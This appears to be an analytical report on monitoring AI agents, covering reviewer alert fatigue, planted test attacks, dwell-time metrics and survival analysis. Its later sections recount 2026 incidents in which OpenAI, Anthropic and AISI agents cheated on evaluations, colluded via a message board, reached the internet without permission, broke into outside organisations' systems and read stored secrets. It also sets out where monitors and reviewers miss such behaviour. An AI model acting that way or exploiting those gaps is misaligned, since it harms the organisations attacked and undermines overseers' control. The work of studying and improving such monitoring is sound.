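Even a perfect second stage cannot catch incidents that the first stage misses. Anthropic's smaller search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and no later reviewer could have spotted the incident it left out. This is a good argument for a broad first stage when the second is accurate and costs little to run, and for a stricter one when flags go straight to people.

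A company could check what a filter is losing by having people read some of the flags it discards. This is better than searching unflagged traffic, but it is still a poor method. If the filter wrongly discards one harmful transcript among 9,500 flags, a team that reads five discarded flags a week would need about 36 years to read them all. Planting 20 attacks among the incoming flags would provide much better evidence within a week, especially if some of the attacks resembled accidents rather than sabotage.

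## Alert fatigue among the people who review flags

Once a flag gets past the filters, a person has to decide whether it matters. Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention and judgement when most alerts are false. The term covers three problems that often occur together. Reviewers may have more alerts than they have time to review, and they may stop trusting a monitor that is usually wrong. Even well-rested reviewers may overlook harmful cases because they are rare. Hiring more people helps with the workload, but it won't restore trust in the monitor or make harmful cases less rare.

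### More alerts than hours

If 500 flags a week reach people and each takes 15 minutes to review, the team needs 125 hours a week, or slightly more than three full-time reviewers. One reviewer working 40 hours a week could read 160 flags properly and leave 340 unread, or spend just under five minutes on each of the 500. A company that counts only closed flags would prefer that the reviewer rush through all 500.

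Computer security teams have had this problem for years. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. Twelve of the 20 survey respondents agreed that most intrusion detection systems produce an overwhelming number of alerts, and 4 disagreed. Participants who reported more than 100,000 alerts a day worked in large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts. That works out to more than 5,000 alerts a day per analyst, or less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour day. Nobody can investigate alerts that quickly, so software has to combine or discard most of them first.

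AI companies have a similar mismatch. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and people review about 50 of them, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected from the company's publications. At 15 minutes each, reading every flag would take 25,000 hours a week, or 625 full-time reviewers, while reading 50 takes 12.5 hours. The overload therefore leaves almost all flags unread, but it may not make Anthropic's researchers any less alert when they read a transcript.

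Pistillo and colleagues consider a sudden incident that produces 5,000 flags. Reviewing them at 50 a week would take nearly two years. They accept that a company could review flags faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe case.

Fifteen minutes may also be far too short for an agent's transcript. Semafor describes METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had roughly 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents had also sent each other over 70,000 files and messages. Even if each investigator worked eight hours a day, they had less than seven minutes per transcript. Reading a million tokens at 250 words a minute would take about 50 hours. Reviewers of such transcripts have to rely on searches, summaries or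 excerpts, so estimates of their workload should include the time spent checking that these haven't left out something important.

### Distrust learned from false alarms

In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. A new malware detector had raised a high-risk alarm, and a security team in Bangalore passed it to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did not act on it. The detector could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but staff had switched off that feature. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the alarm may have contributed, and say that security teams commonly avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. The case is a good example of the harm distrust can do, but it is only weak evidence of how often distrust leads teams to miss real attacks.

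The 99% in the study's title comes from one analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that are false. Other practitioners' experience varied widely. One survey respondent reported that 1 in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, while another reported 50 in every 200.

The interviews also show that "false positive" can mean two different things. Sometimes a rule fires when nothing relevant has happened. More often, in these analysts' experience, the rule detects what it was written to detect, but the activity is innocent, which one analyst called a benign trigger. For example, one security team had a customer that sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack, but the team couldn't turn the rule off because it might one day detect a real attack.

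This distinction may explain a disagreement in the research. Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed people in security operations centres for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. Alahmadi and colleagues report that the study found analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. An analyst who doesn't count benign triggers as false positives could say this and still spend most of the day dismissing harmless alarms. Kokulu and colleagues also found that managers and analysts disagreed about what was wrong in their centres, so a company should probably ask the people who read the flags rather than their managers.

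Both studies rely heavily on practitioners' accounts of their work, and neither measured whether distrust makes people miss more attacks. False alarms can also lead reviewers to report more rather than less. Some of the analysts in the Oxford interviews worked for firms that monitor other companies' systems, and they passed on almost anything suspicious because they feared blame or fines if they stayed silent. How reviewers respond to a noisy monitor therefore depends partly on whether their employer punishes missed attacks or needless reports.

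Monitors of AI agents will flag many harmless actions, because agents have legitimate reasons to delete files, test security and change permissions. Unlike many older tools, an AI monitor can explain each flag in ordinary language. Analysts in the interviews complained about alarms that gave no reason or context. A written explanation should help a reviewer recognise a harmless case quickly, if it is accurate and the reviewer can see what the user asked the agent to do.

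### Missing rare targets

If one flag in 500 marks a harmful action, a reviewer who dismisses every flag unread will be right 99.8% of the time and will seldom find out about the exceptions. Conscientious people can drift towards the same habit. In visual search experiments, where people look for a target among other objects on a screen, they miss a larger share of targets when few screens contain one. They tend to stop looking sooner and to require stronger evidence before reporting a target. This happens even when people are rested, so shorter shifts are unlikely to solve the problem. Airport security has long had the same concern. Inserting fake weapons into screeners' X-ray images makes targets less rare and also measures how many the screeners find.

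The effect probably carries over to transcripts, since a reviewer who has read 200 harmless ones has reason to skim the next. But searching an image takes seconds, while reviewing a transcript takes minutes and requires judgement about what the agent was allowed to do, so the size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to how many attacks a reviewer would miss. It is also unclear how rare harmful cases are among the 50 transcripts Anthropic's researchers read each week, because a summarising tool has already moved the most worrying actions to the top.

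Reviewers miss real threats even when these are fairly common. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts six past cases from the analysts' own security operations centre in Europe. The analysts had their usual tools and 30 minutes for all six cases, and did not know how many were real threats. Two were real, one a connection to a server that attackers controlled and the other a malicious script.

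The analysts recognised these two threats in 19 of 24 judgements, or 79%. Of the other five, four were wrong and one was blank. They correctly dismissed the four false alarms in 41 of 48 judgements, or 85%. The 79% is based on only two real threats from a single centre, so it could easily be much higher or lower elsewhere. A third of the cases in this exercise were real, and the analysts knew that researchers were watching, so an ordinary queue with one real threat in 500 would probably be harder.

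### The training environments that reviewers dismissed

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its human reviewers had in some cases dismissed correctly flagged training environments as false positives, so flawed practice tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

Anthropic didn't say how often this happened or why. Overload seems a more plausible explanation than rarity, because faults were common that spring and staff were already struggling to keep up with them. Distrust may also have contributed. Anthropic expects to work more closely with environment owners to make its monitors more precise.

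Unclear standards are another possibility, and Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should prevent some careless dismissals but will probably slow each review. If the time per flag rose from 15 minutes to 20, the 500 flags in the earlier example would take 167 hours instead of 125. Without more staff or fewer flags, the stricter criteria could add to the overload.

Wrongly dismissing a flag about training can do lasting damage. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the model was willing to attack outside systems and tamper with its own reward, and it behaved worse than any publicly available model given the same tests. Anthropic concentrated the faults on purpose, so the experiment can't show how much harm a few dismissed flags would do. However, the company suspects that imperfect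 quality control of its environments may have contributed to the summer's incidents.

Mistaken dismissals also make a monitor's measured precision too low. Suppose 30 of 100 flags are correct and reviewers wrongly dismiss 10 of those 30. The company will calculate a precision of 20% instead of 30%, and may raise the monitor's threshold to reduce apparent false alarms, some of which were reviewers' errors. Before adjusting a monitor based on reviewers' verdicts, the company should have someone else recheck a sample of the dismissals.

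### Measuring how well reviewers perform

Companies have measured little of this so far. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic has not tested its summarising tool or its reviewers in depth, and that OpenAI still plans to set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be.

The most useful measure is the share of planted attacks that reviewers escalate, out of those that reach them. GovAI wants companies to publish this figure, among others. The planted attacks should arrive in the ordinary queue with the same kind of summary as any other flag. As with a monitor, the company also needs a false-positive rate, which here is the share of harmless flags that reviewers escalate.

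A small team can measure its reviewers' recall without much extra work by having testers add two planted attacks to the weekly pile of roughly 50 transcripts. After six months, reviewers who had escalated 47 of the 52 planted attacks would have an estimated recall of 90%, with a 95% interval of about 79% to 97%. But two attacks a week may be far more than reviewers would otherwise see, which could keep them unusually alert. The estimate would then probably be higher than their recall on real attacks.

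Planted cases can also help a company find out which kind of fatigue its reviewers have. To test for overload, it can compare how often reviewers escalate similar planted attacks in busy and quiet weeks. To test for distrust, it can present some planted cases as flags from a monitor with many false alarms and others as flags from a more reliable one. To test the effect of rarity, it can vary how often it plants cases.

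These comparisons need far more cases than a single estimate of recall. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 70%, a company would need about 62 planted attacks in each condition, which would take 31 weeks at two a week. The rarity test would take even longer, since planting one attack per 100 transcripts in a queue of 50 a week produces only 26 a year. A company whose reviewers read so few transcripts could test for overload within about a year, but would remain quite uncertain about the effect of rarity.

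Agreement between reviewers is easier to measure because it doesn't require planted attacks. Two people independently read the same flags, and the company counts how often they reach the same verdict. The raw percentage is misleading when nearly everything is harmless. Suppose that each reviewer escalates 20 of 1,000 flags and they have 10 in common. They agree on 98% of the flags, but they would agree on about 96% if each had picked 20 at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

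κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Agreement corrected for chance is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

The same overlap gives a rough estimate of how many harmful cases both reviewers missed. If all their escalations were correct, the second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20 harmful cases, which suggests a recall of about 50%. The second reviewer found 20 cases in total, so there would be about 40 harmful cases, of which the two together found 30 and missed 10. This assumes that their misses are independent, but a subtle attack is likely to fool both of them, so the true number of misses is probably higher.

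Time per case is easy to record but hard to interpret. A reviewer may dismiss a flag quickly because it is an obvious false alarm or because they didn't really read the transcript. In the study by Moosmann and colleagues, one analyst finished in 18 of the 30 minutes and was very confident, but had not looked at the detailed fields in the alerts and was among the weakest performers. Unusually short reviews of long transcripts are worth checking, but making speed a target would be a mistake. Some security operations centres already judge analysts by how many cases they close, and Alahmadi and colleagues link this pressure to errors and burnout.

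Reviewers' explanations can reveal problems that aren't visible in their verdicts. Of the 72 judgements that Moosmann and colleagues collected, 60 were correct, but only 22 came with a correct explanation. In one case, 11 of the 12 analysts rightly dismissed an alarm about developers' network traffic, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Analysts often complained that they lacked information that was available in their tools. Neither experience nor confidence reliably predicted good explanations.

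Intuition built on years of similar alarms can be good, but it may fail on an unfamiliar attack, which is the case that matters most with a new AI model. Some analysts may also have known more than they wrote down under time pressure. One weak explanation in the study was that the action had been prevented, so everything was fine. A reviewer of AI agents who reasoned this way would dismiss a blocked attempt at sabotage, even though it would be important evidence about the model. Asking reviewers for a sentence or two on why each flag they dismiss is harmless, and having a colleague grade a sample, would expose this reasoning and take a modest amount of time.

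### Letting a model do the first triage

An AI model can save reviewers' attention by examining the flags first and passing on only those that seem serious. Companies already do this; for example, Anthropic had Claude review the millions of flags from its archive search.

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues a few years ago, 18 of 20 security analysts agreed that automated systems could not handle the detection and preliminary analysis of threats alone. But their tools mostly matched fixed patterns, and only two respondents reported using machine learning. A current model can read a whole transcript, look up the agent's permissions and write an explanation, which is much closer to the work those analysts thought required a person.

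Whether triage helps depends largely on how much people could read without it. Let *a* be the share of flags that people could read unaided, and *m* the share of harmful flags that the model passes on. If people can read everything the model sends them, and judge it equally well, triage finds more harm whenever *m* is greater than *a*. The reviewer with 40 hours and 500 flags could read a random 32% of them, and would see 32% of the harmful ones on average. A model that cut the pile to 160 and kept 80% of the harmful flags would raise that to 80%. If a team had enough people to read all 500, the same model would make them miss a fifth of the harmful flags, and the only benefit would be saved time. Anthropic's researchers read about 0.05% of flagged transcripts, so the company needs some form of automated triage.

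Triage should help with the other kinds of fatigue too. If 5 of the 500 flags were harmful and the model kept 4 of them among the 160, the harmful share would rise from 1% to 2.5%. Reviewers would see real problems more often and have more reason to trust the flags they receive.

The main objection is that the model also misses things, and its misses may be less varied than people's. Reviewers differ in what they notice, but one model with one set of instructions could make the same mistake across thousands of transcripts. It may also share blind spots with the agents it checks, as Pistillo and colleagues warn, particularly if the same company trained both. Planted attacks should therefore go through the triage stage as well as the human queue.

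The model can also influence how reviewers judge the cases it passes on. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which experimenters secretly assigned AI agents to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, and advice on a decision differs from a summary of a transcript. But a reviewer who reads a reassuring summary first may well look less carefully at the agent's actions. The company could have reviewers read the actions in a sample of cases and record a verdict before they see the model's summary. If reviewers escalate many more planted attacks this way than when they read the summary first, the summaries are doing more harm than the time they save can justify.

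Flags that a model closes without human review also need separate counts, as Pistillo and colleagues recommend, because the total of "reviewed" flags could otherwise rise while people read fewer. A model could also recheck every flag that people dismiss and return it for a second review if the model's conclusion differs. This would directly address the mistake that Anthropic found with its training environments. It would add to the workload, but only in cases where a person and a model had reached different conclusions.

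## Dwell time and the other measures of delay

A reviewer can judge a flag correctly but only after the damage is done, so evaluators should report a measure of delay along with a monitor's recall. The best-known measure in computer security is dwell time, the time from the start of an intrusion or harmful course of action to its detection. Teams disagree about when to start and stop counting, and they usually leave out undetected intrusions.

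### The clock of an incident

Take an invented case in which an AI agent switches off a database's backups without permission.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful act | The agent switches off the backups | 09:00 |
| First evidence | A scheduled backup fails to appear | 10:00 |
| Log entry | The session ends and its transcript reaches the log | 10:30 |
| Monitor score | The monitor reads the transcript and scores it | 11:00 |
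| Alert | The system sends the case to a reviewer | 11:05 |
| Acknowledgement | The reviewer opens it | 13:00 |
| Confirmation | The reviewer establishes that the agent did harm | 15:00 |
| Containment | Staff remove the agent's access and restart the backups | 16:00 |

The common measures of delay each cover a stretch of this clock, and for some of them the stretch varies from team to team.

| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | In this case |
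|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | First harmful act | Confirmation, or sometimes the alert | 2 hours 5 minutes to 6 hours |
| Time to detect | First harmful act, first evidence or log entry | Alert or confirmation | 35 minutes to 6 hours |
| Time to acknowledge | Alert | Acknowledgement | 1 hour 55 minutes |
| Time to contain | First harmful act or confirmation | Containment | 1 to 7 hours |

For the same incident, one team could report a time to detect of 6 hours, counting from the harmful act to confirmation that the alert was real, while another could report 35 minutes, counting from the log entry to the alert. The second figure leaves out the hour and a half between the act and the log entry, and the nearly four hours between the alert and its confirmation.

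Donohue recommends the longer version in *Cybersecurity metrics that matter (and how to measure them)*. Donohue's employer, the security company Red Canary, could report an impressively low figure if it measured only up to the moment its software first picked up a potential threat. But the software also picks up many millions of harmless events a year, which the company later suppresses, so this moment is a poor definition of detection. The time of the alert is still worth recording because it separates the earlier delay caused by the logs and the monitor from the later delay caused by the reviewers.

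The security vendor Armor uses an even longer definition, counting dwell time until the attacker is completely gone, which would make it 7 hours here. Time to acknowledge is more clearly defined, but Rootly, which sells incident-management software, warns that staff with a target for it will acknowledge alerts quickly without necessarily dealing with them.

The start time of an intrusion is usually an estimate. Investigators work backwards to the earliest activity they can find, so the measured delay is a lower bound on the real one, as Metabase's *What is mean time to detect (MTTD)* points out. The bound can be very loose when logs are missing. In Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intrusions that used the stealthy BRICKSTORM malware went undetected for an average of 393 days, while organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days. A victim that dated a 393-day intrusion from its oldest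 surviving log would report a dwell time of at most 90 days and miss the first ten months.

### What Mandiant's figures cover

Mandiant, part of Google, investigates computer break-ins for clients. Its 2026 report draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work and covers targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The global median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. That was still far below the 2015 median of 146 days, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026).

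Dwell time depends heavily on who finds the intrusion. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports a median of about 9 days when organisations discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 days when they learned of it from outside. Victims discovered it themselves in 52% of cases. An outside organisation told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%, often with a ransom demand.

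Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Both kinds of case had a median dwell time of 122 days. Slightly fewer intrusions were detected within a week than in 2024, and more took between a week and six months to detect. Spies often establish themselves on network equipment that cannot run standard security software. They also use tools already on the victim's systems, imitate administrators and delete their traces.

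The overall median can rise without defenders becoming slower. If one kind of intrusion typically takes a week to find and another takes four months, the median rises as the second kind becomes more common. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8% in 2024. Victims also found a larger share of intrusions themselves in 2025, and the median for those intrusions fell slightly. It had been 10 days in 2024, according to *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025).

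The mix can also lower the median. In 2024 it was only 5 days when the attackers announced themselves. A ransom note ends the dwell time even though the defenders have detected nothing, so a wave of ransomware can make detection look faster. This may explain some of the long decline since 2015.

The figure for outside notification is harder to compare across years. Help Net Security reports a rise from 11 days to 25, but Kutscher gave 26 days for 2024 cases in which an outside organisation notified the victim. The 11-day figure may combine those cases with the much quicker ones in which the attackers notified the victim themselves. The delay more than doubled if the 25-day figure also combines them, but hardly changed if it covers only outside organisations.

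Defenders can also be too late even when dwell time is short. Donohue distinguishes dwell time from breakout time, the time an attacker needs to get from initial access to the next objective. In some of Mandiant's cases, one group broke in and then handed its access to another. The median time to the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. A team that took an hour to detect the break-in would usually have detected it before the hand-off in 2022, but usually after it in 2025.

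### The intrusions nobody has found

Mandiant can only investigate intrusions that somebody has discovered, and any company's own records have the same limit. Suppose attackers break into ten systems. The defenders find six of the intrusions, after 2, 4, 6, 10, 14 and 20 days, and the other four are still hidden at day 100. The median for those six is 8 days, but the median for all ten is 17 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values (14 and 20), however long the other four remain hidden.

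The mean of the six is about 9 days. If the defenders then find one of the hidden intrusions at day 300, the mean rises to 356/7, or about 51 days. Detection now looks five times slower, even though it has improved from six intrusions to seven. Basing a manager's bonus on this number would therefore discourage the manager from looking for old intrusions.

A team that gets worse at finding stealthy attackers may report a shorter mean dwell time, because the longest cases are missing from its records. So a falling mean is ambiguous unless the team also knows what share of intrusions it finds.

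### Survival analysis and planted attacks

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know that each of these patients survived at least until the end of the study, but not how much longer each will live. Statisticians call such cases censored and use methods called survival analysis to include them. When these methods are applied to detection, "survival" means remaining undetected.

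The usual tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate of *S*(*t*), the probability that a case is still undetected after time *t*:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁) × (1 − *d*₂/*n*₂) × …

The product has one factor for each time up to *t* at which a detection occurred. In each factor, *d* is the number of cases detected at that time, and *n* is the number still undetected and under observation just before it.

Suppose the ten intrusions are attacks the company itself planted, and two of the four undetected ones began only 8 days ago. After the detections on days 2, 4 and 6, *S* is 70%. The two recent attacks have not been observed beyond day 8, so five undetected attacks remain under observation on day 10. The defenders find one of them that day, and *S* falls to 70% × 4/5, or 56%. On day 14, they find one of the remaining four, and *S* falls to 42%. This is the first time *S* is below 50%, so the median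 delay is 14 days. Leaving out all the undetected attacks would give a median of 8 days, while treating the two recent ones as if they had stayed hidden for months would give 17.

Miyagawa and Ebihara studied this for software that monitors a data stream and raises an alarm when something changes (*Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, 2026). The conventional method averages the delay over the changes that the detector caught before the recording ended. They proved that cutting recordings short biases this average downwards, and that the Kaplan-Meier average is no more biased if the follow-up is long enough. They tested both methods on 51,326 smartphone sensor recordings of people's movements. With strict thresholds, the detectors often raised no alarm before a recording ended, and the conventional averages became erratic. The Kaplan-Meier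 averages were steadier because they used the same number of recordings at every threshold.

The study pairs each delay with the average time until a false alarm, because a more sensitive alarm threshold can shorten both. A company that publishes a delay should therefore also publish the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

Survival analysis cannot estimate what happens after observation ends. In the original example, where the company has watched all ten intrusions for 100 days, the 90th percentile of the delay (the time by which defenders find nine in ten) is above 100 days, and it can't be estimated more precisely without further assumptions. The method also assumes that when observation ends is unrelated to how close a case was to detection. If testers called off planted attacks whenever staff began to ask questions, the estimated delay would be too high. Miyagawa and Ebihara warn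 that this kind of error grows sharply when observation tends to stop just before detection.

The most serious limit of survival analysis for dwell time is that someone has to know the undetected cases exist. With software vulnerabilities this is easy, because a company has a list of those it has not yet patched. Voicu and Fouque, writing for the security company Elastic, recommend survival analysis for such lists because teams often exclude unpatched vulnerabilities, and those open longest are the most worrying. It would work equally well for alerts waiting for a reviewer. But a company with four hidden intrusions has no record of them, so its data would contain only the six it found.

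Planted attacks solve this problem because the testers know when each one began and which ones nobody has found. *Novelty Detection in Network Traffic* (Bradley, Alhajjar and Bastian, 2023) combines the two methods, using Kaplan-Meier curves to estimate how long a detector took to notice attacks injected into network traffic. Mandiant also advises organisations to have testers imitate current attackers and to time how long security staff take to detect and respond. As with planted tests of recall, the accuracy of the results depends on how closely the planted attacks resemble real ones.

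Even a small test can put a useful upper bound on the median delay. If a team plants five attacks and finds all of them within a day, it can be 95% confident that it finds more than half of such attacks within a day, because if it found only half, the chance of finding all five would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To be as confident that it finds more than 90% within a day, it would need to find 29 out of 29.

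### Which number to report

Donohue gives the example of a team that detects five threats after 10, 12, 15, 18 and 1,440 minutes. The mean is 299 minutes, which is far from all five times, while the median of 15 describes the typical case well. A team can also calculate the median before it has found every planted attack, as long as it has found more than half.

But a median hides the slowest cases, which may include the worst ones. In the example with the seven discovered intrusions, the 300-day case accounts for 84% of the total time attackers spent undetected, but finding it moves the median only from 8 days to 10. *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient* (Brooker, 2026) makes a related argument about outages at online services. If half of outages last no more than 30 minutes but one in 100 lasts ten hours or longer, the mean can be just over an hour. But customers are more likely to run into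 a long outage than a short one, so the average outage they experience lasts about six hours. Brooker therefore dislikes averages that discard extreme values.

An upper percentile, such as the 90th, covers the slow cases without letting one of them determine the result. Donohue also suggests choosing a time limit and counting how many threats take longer than that to detect. This is probably the best single measure for planted attacks, because an undetected attack counts as a failure once the limit passes, and the team does not have to guess when it will end. With a limit of one week, the defenders in the example found 3 of the 10 intrusions in time. Their records would show 3 of 6, because they include only the six intrusions found by day 100.

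### The dispute over mean-time metrics

The sharpest criticism of average delays comes from site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running. Their standard measure has long been MTTR, the mean time to repair, recover or resolve, depending on who is using it. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, uses simulations to show that such averages are poorly suited to decisions and trend analysis.

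The simulations randomly divided real incidents into two groups and shortened those in one group, as if the company had bought a product that always worked. They then compared the groups' mean durations. Blameless, a vendor of incident software, quotes the results for three companies. The mean appeared to get worse in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, even though every simulation had shortened the incidents in one group.

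*Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) describes a repetition of the experiment with about 7,000 public incidents from nine or ten companies. About a third of the time, the mean rose even though the researchers had shortened half of the incidents. Most incidents in the Nash team's database of almost 10,000 reports were short, but a few were extremely long. One 116-hour incident that raised a company's average was only an update to some logs.

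Averages can also show trends where none exist. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated months with 25 incidents each, drawing every duration from the same heavily skewed distribution with a true mean of 15 minutes. The monthly mean started below 5 minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, then drifted back down over the next five months. A manager could easily have credited a new policy for the decline. Because the simulation used an extreme distribution, it doesn't show how often such false trends occur.

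A team needs more incidents to detect a smaller change. For durations spread like those in Brooker's example, a rough calculation suggests that a team would need about 6,000 incidents before a 10% improvement and 6,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it in the mean. Comparing the logarithms of the durations, which gives extreme cases less influence, would reduce this to about 2,300 on each side. If the improvement halved every delay, about 170 incidents on each side would be enough for the mean and 55 for the logarithms. Few security teams confirm thousands of serious intrusions, so most can hope to detect only large improvements in their records.

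Nash's other objections also apply to medians. People decide when an incident started and ended, often inconsistently, and the database showed no meaningful link between an incident's length and its severity. Nash would prefer that teams study individual incidents in depth and, if managers insist on numbers, count things such as the people and teams involved in each response.

The finding about severity probably applies less to dwell time than to repair time. An outage can last for days because a harmless fault is tedious to fix, whereas an undetected attacker can use each extra day to do more damage. Donohue concedes that the exact relationship between dwell time and damage is hard to determine, but expects longer intrusions to be generally worse. But 20 days of access to an unimportant machine may do less harm than 20 minutes on a critical one, so a team should report delays separately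 for each severity level.

Defenders of time metrics mostly argue for using them carefully. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* describes how Microsoft Azure tracked its times to detect and mitigate incidents against goals. Azure used percentiles where the data were sparse or skewed and studied the outliers individually. Donohue also sees value in tracking delays over time if a team always measures them in the same way. Timing each stage separately can also show where a delay arises. If acknowledgement takes two hours and the other stages take minutes, the team needs more reviewers or better rotas, and a faster monitor would hardly help.

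People were still arguing about MTTR in 2026, when a keynote speaker at a major reliability conference brought it back. On a podcast that Google (2026) recorded there, one engineer complained that Davidovič had killed the metric, "and yet the zombie rises again". The host replied that MTTR makes no sense but people still use it to make decisions, so presenting it to them might help if a discussion followed.

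The mean delay across real incidents is a poor measure of whether detection has improved, as critics say, because each period brings a different set of incidents, and the differences between them can easily outweigh any change in the team's performance. Planted attacks avoid much of this difficulty, because a team can run the same set before and after a change and compare the delay for each attack. If 20 attacks each take about half as long to detect as before, the team has good evidence of an improvement, even if the delays range from minutes to weeks. The team still needs to vary the details so that staff and software do not simply learn to recognise the test.

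## How fast a monitor of AI agents has to be

The delay a company can tolerate depends on what its agents can do in that time. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published enough dates from real incidents to calculate dwell times and see which part of the process was slow.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software weaknesses. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates, with times in UTC:

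| Date | What happened | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on an internal server, and a message board develops there | An internal team, around 26 May |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | The same team, at about the same time |
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the server | Security staff, on 5 July, though they had investigated a related alert on 27 June |
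| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | OpenAI, after 19 July |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Hugging Face's systems first leak data to the agents, whose intrusion lasts until 13 July | Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's security staff, who begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI, after contacting Hugging Face |

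OpenAI's dwell time for the Hugging Face intrusion was about nine days, from 11 July to 20 July. Hugging Face detected the same intrusion within five and a half days, but did not know who was behind it. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came 11.5 days after the agents regained internet access on 8 July. Counting from 26 May gives 54 days, but that measures how long the general behaviour continued, since OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity on Hugging Face's platform was part of the July intrusion.

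OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the Hugging Face intrusion. The alert on 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after the intrusion had ended. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. The companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so someone would probably have traced the attack eventually.

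Limited monitoring contributed to this delay, because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on internal coding and had much less coverage of training and evaluations. Logging contributed little, since OpenAI could later reconstruct many of the events to the minute.

The response was at least as big a problem. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and the message board, but advised that the test could continue. They took the server offline on 5 July, nine days after the agents had gained administrator access and only after heavy use had crashed it. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered, though another team had seen it in May.

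Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created an administrator account. Shutting down the models involved took longer. OpenAI had reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped by 23 July, but then found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

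OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what had happened. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research did not test the claim, because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside its scope (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

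A page also would not have helped if staff had responded to it as they did in June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule addresses the June mistake more directly than better detection would.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, and Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. Staff stopped all such evaluations on the first day and by the second had identified three incidents in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

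The earliest of these incidents dates from April, so its dwell time was 12 to 16 weeks. Members of Congress who wrote to Anthropic found this delay troubling. The remaining incident had an even longer dwell time of six to eight months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January, and staff discovered it in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

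Anthropic had the transcripts all along, and people found the first three incidents about a day after they started looking. Nearly all of the delay therefore came from a lack of monitoring, because Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts. The July review missed the January incident, which added between one and five and a half weeks to a delay that was already about six months. The victims were notified three days after the first incidents were found, which was fairly quick, but any stolen credentials could have remained usable during those days.

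*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), discloses a similar case with a much shorter delay. AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 19 of 122 evaluation attempts, according to the technical paper quoted by Willison (2026). The activity ran from 25 to 28 July, so the dwell time was at most four days if detection ended the activity. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that general monitoring had picked up unusual network traffic. One case is not enough to show that network monitoring is faster than reading transcripts, but network monitoring is a useful addition because it does not depend on what an agent writes about its own actions.

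### How many steps an agent takes before anyone stops it

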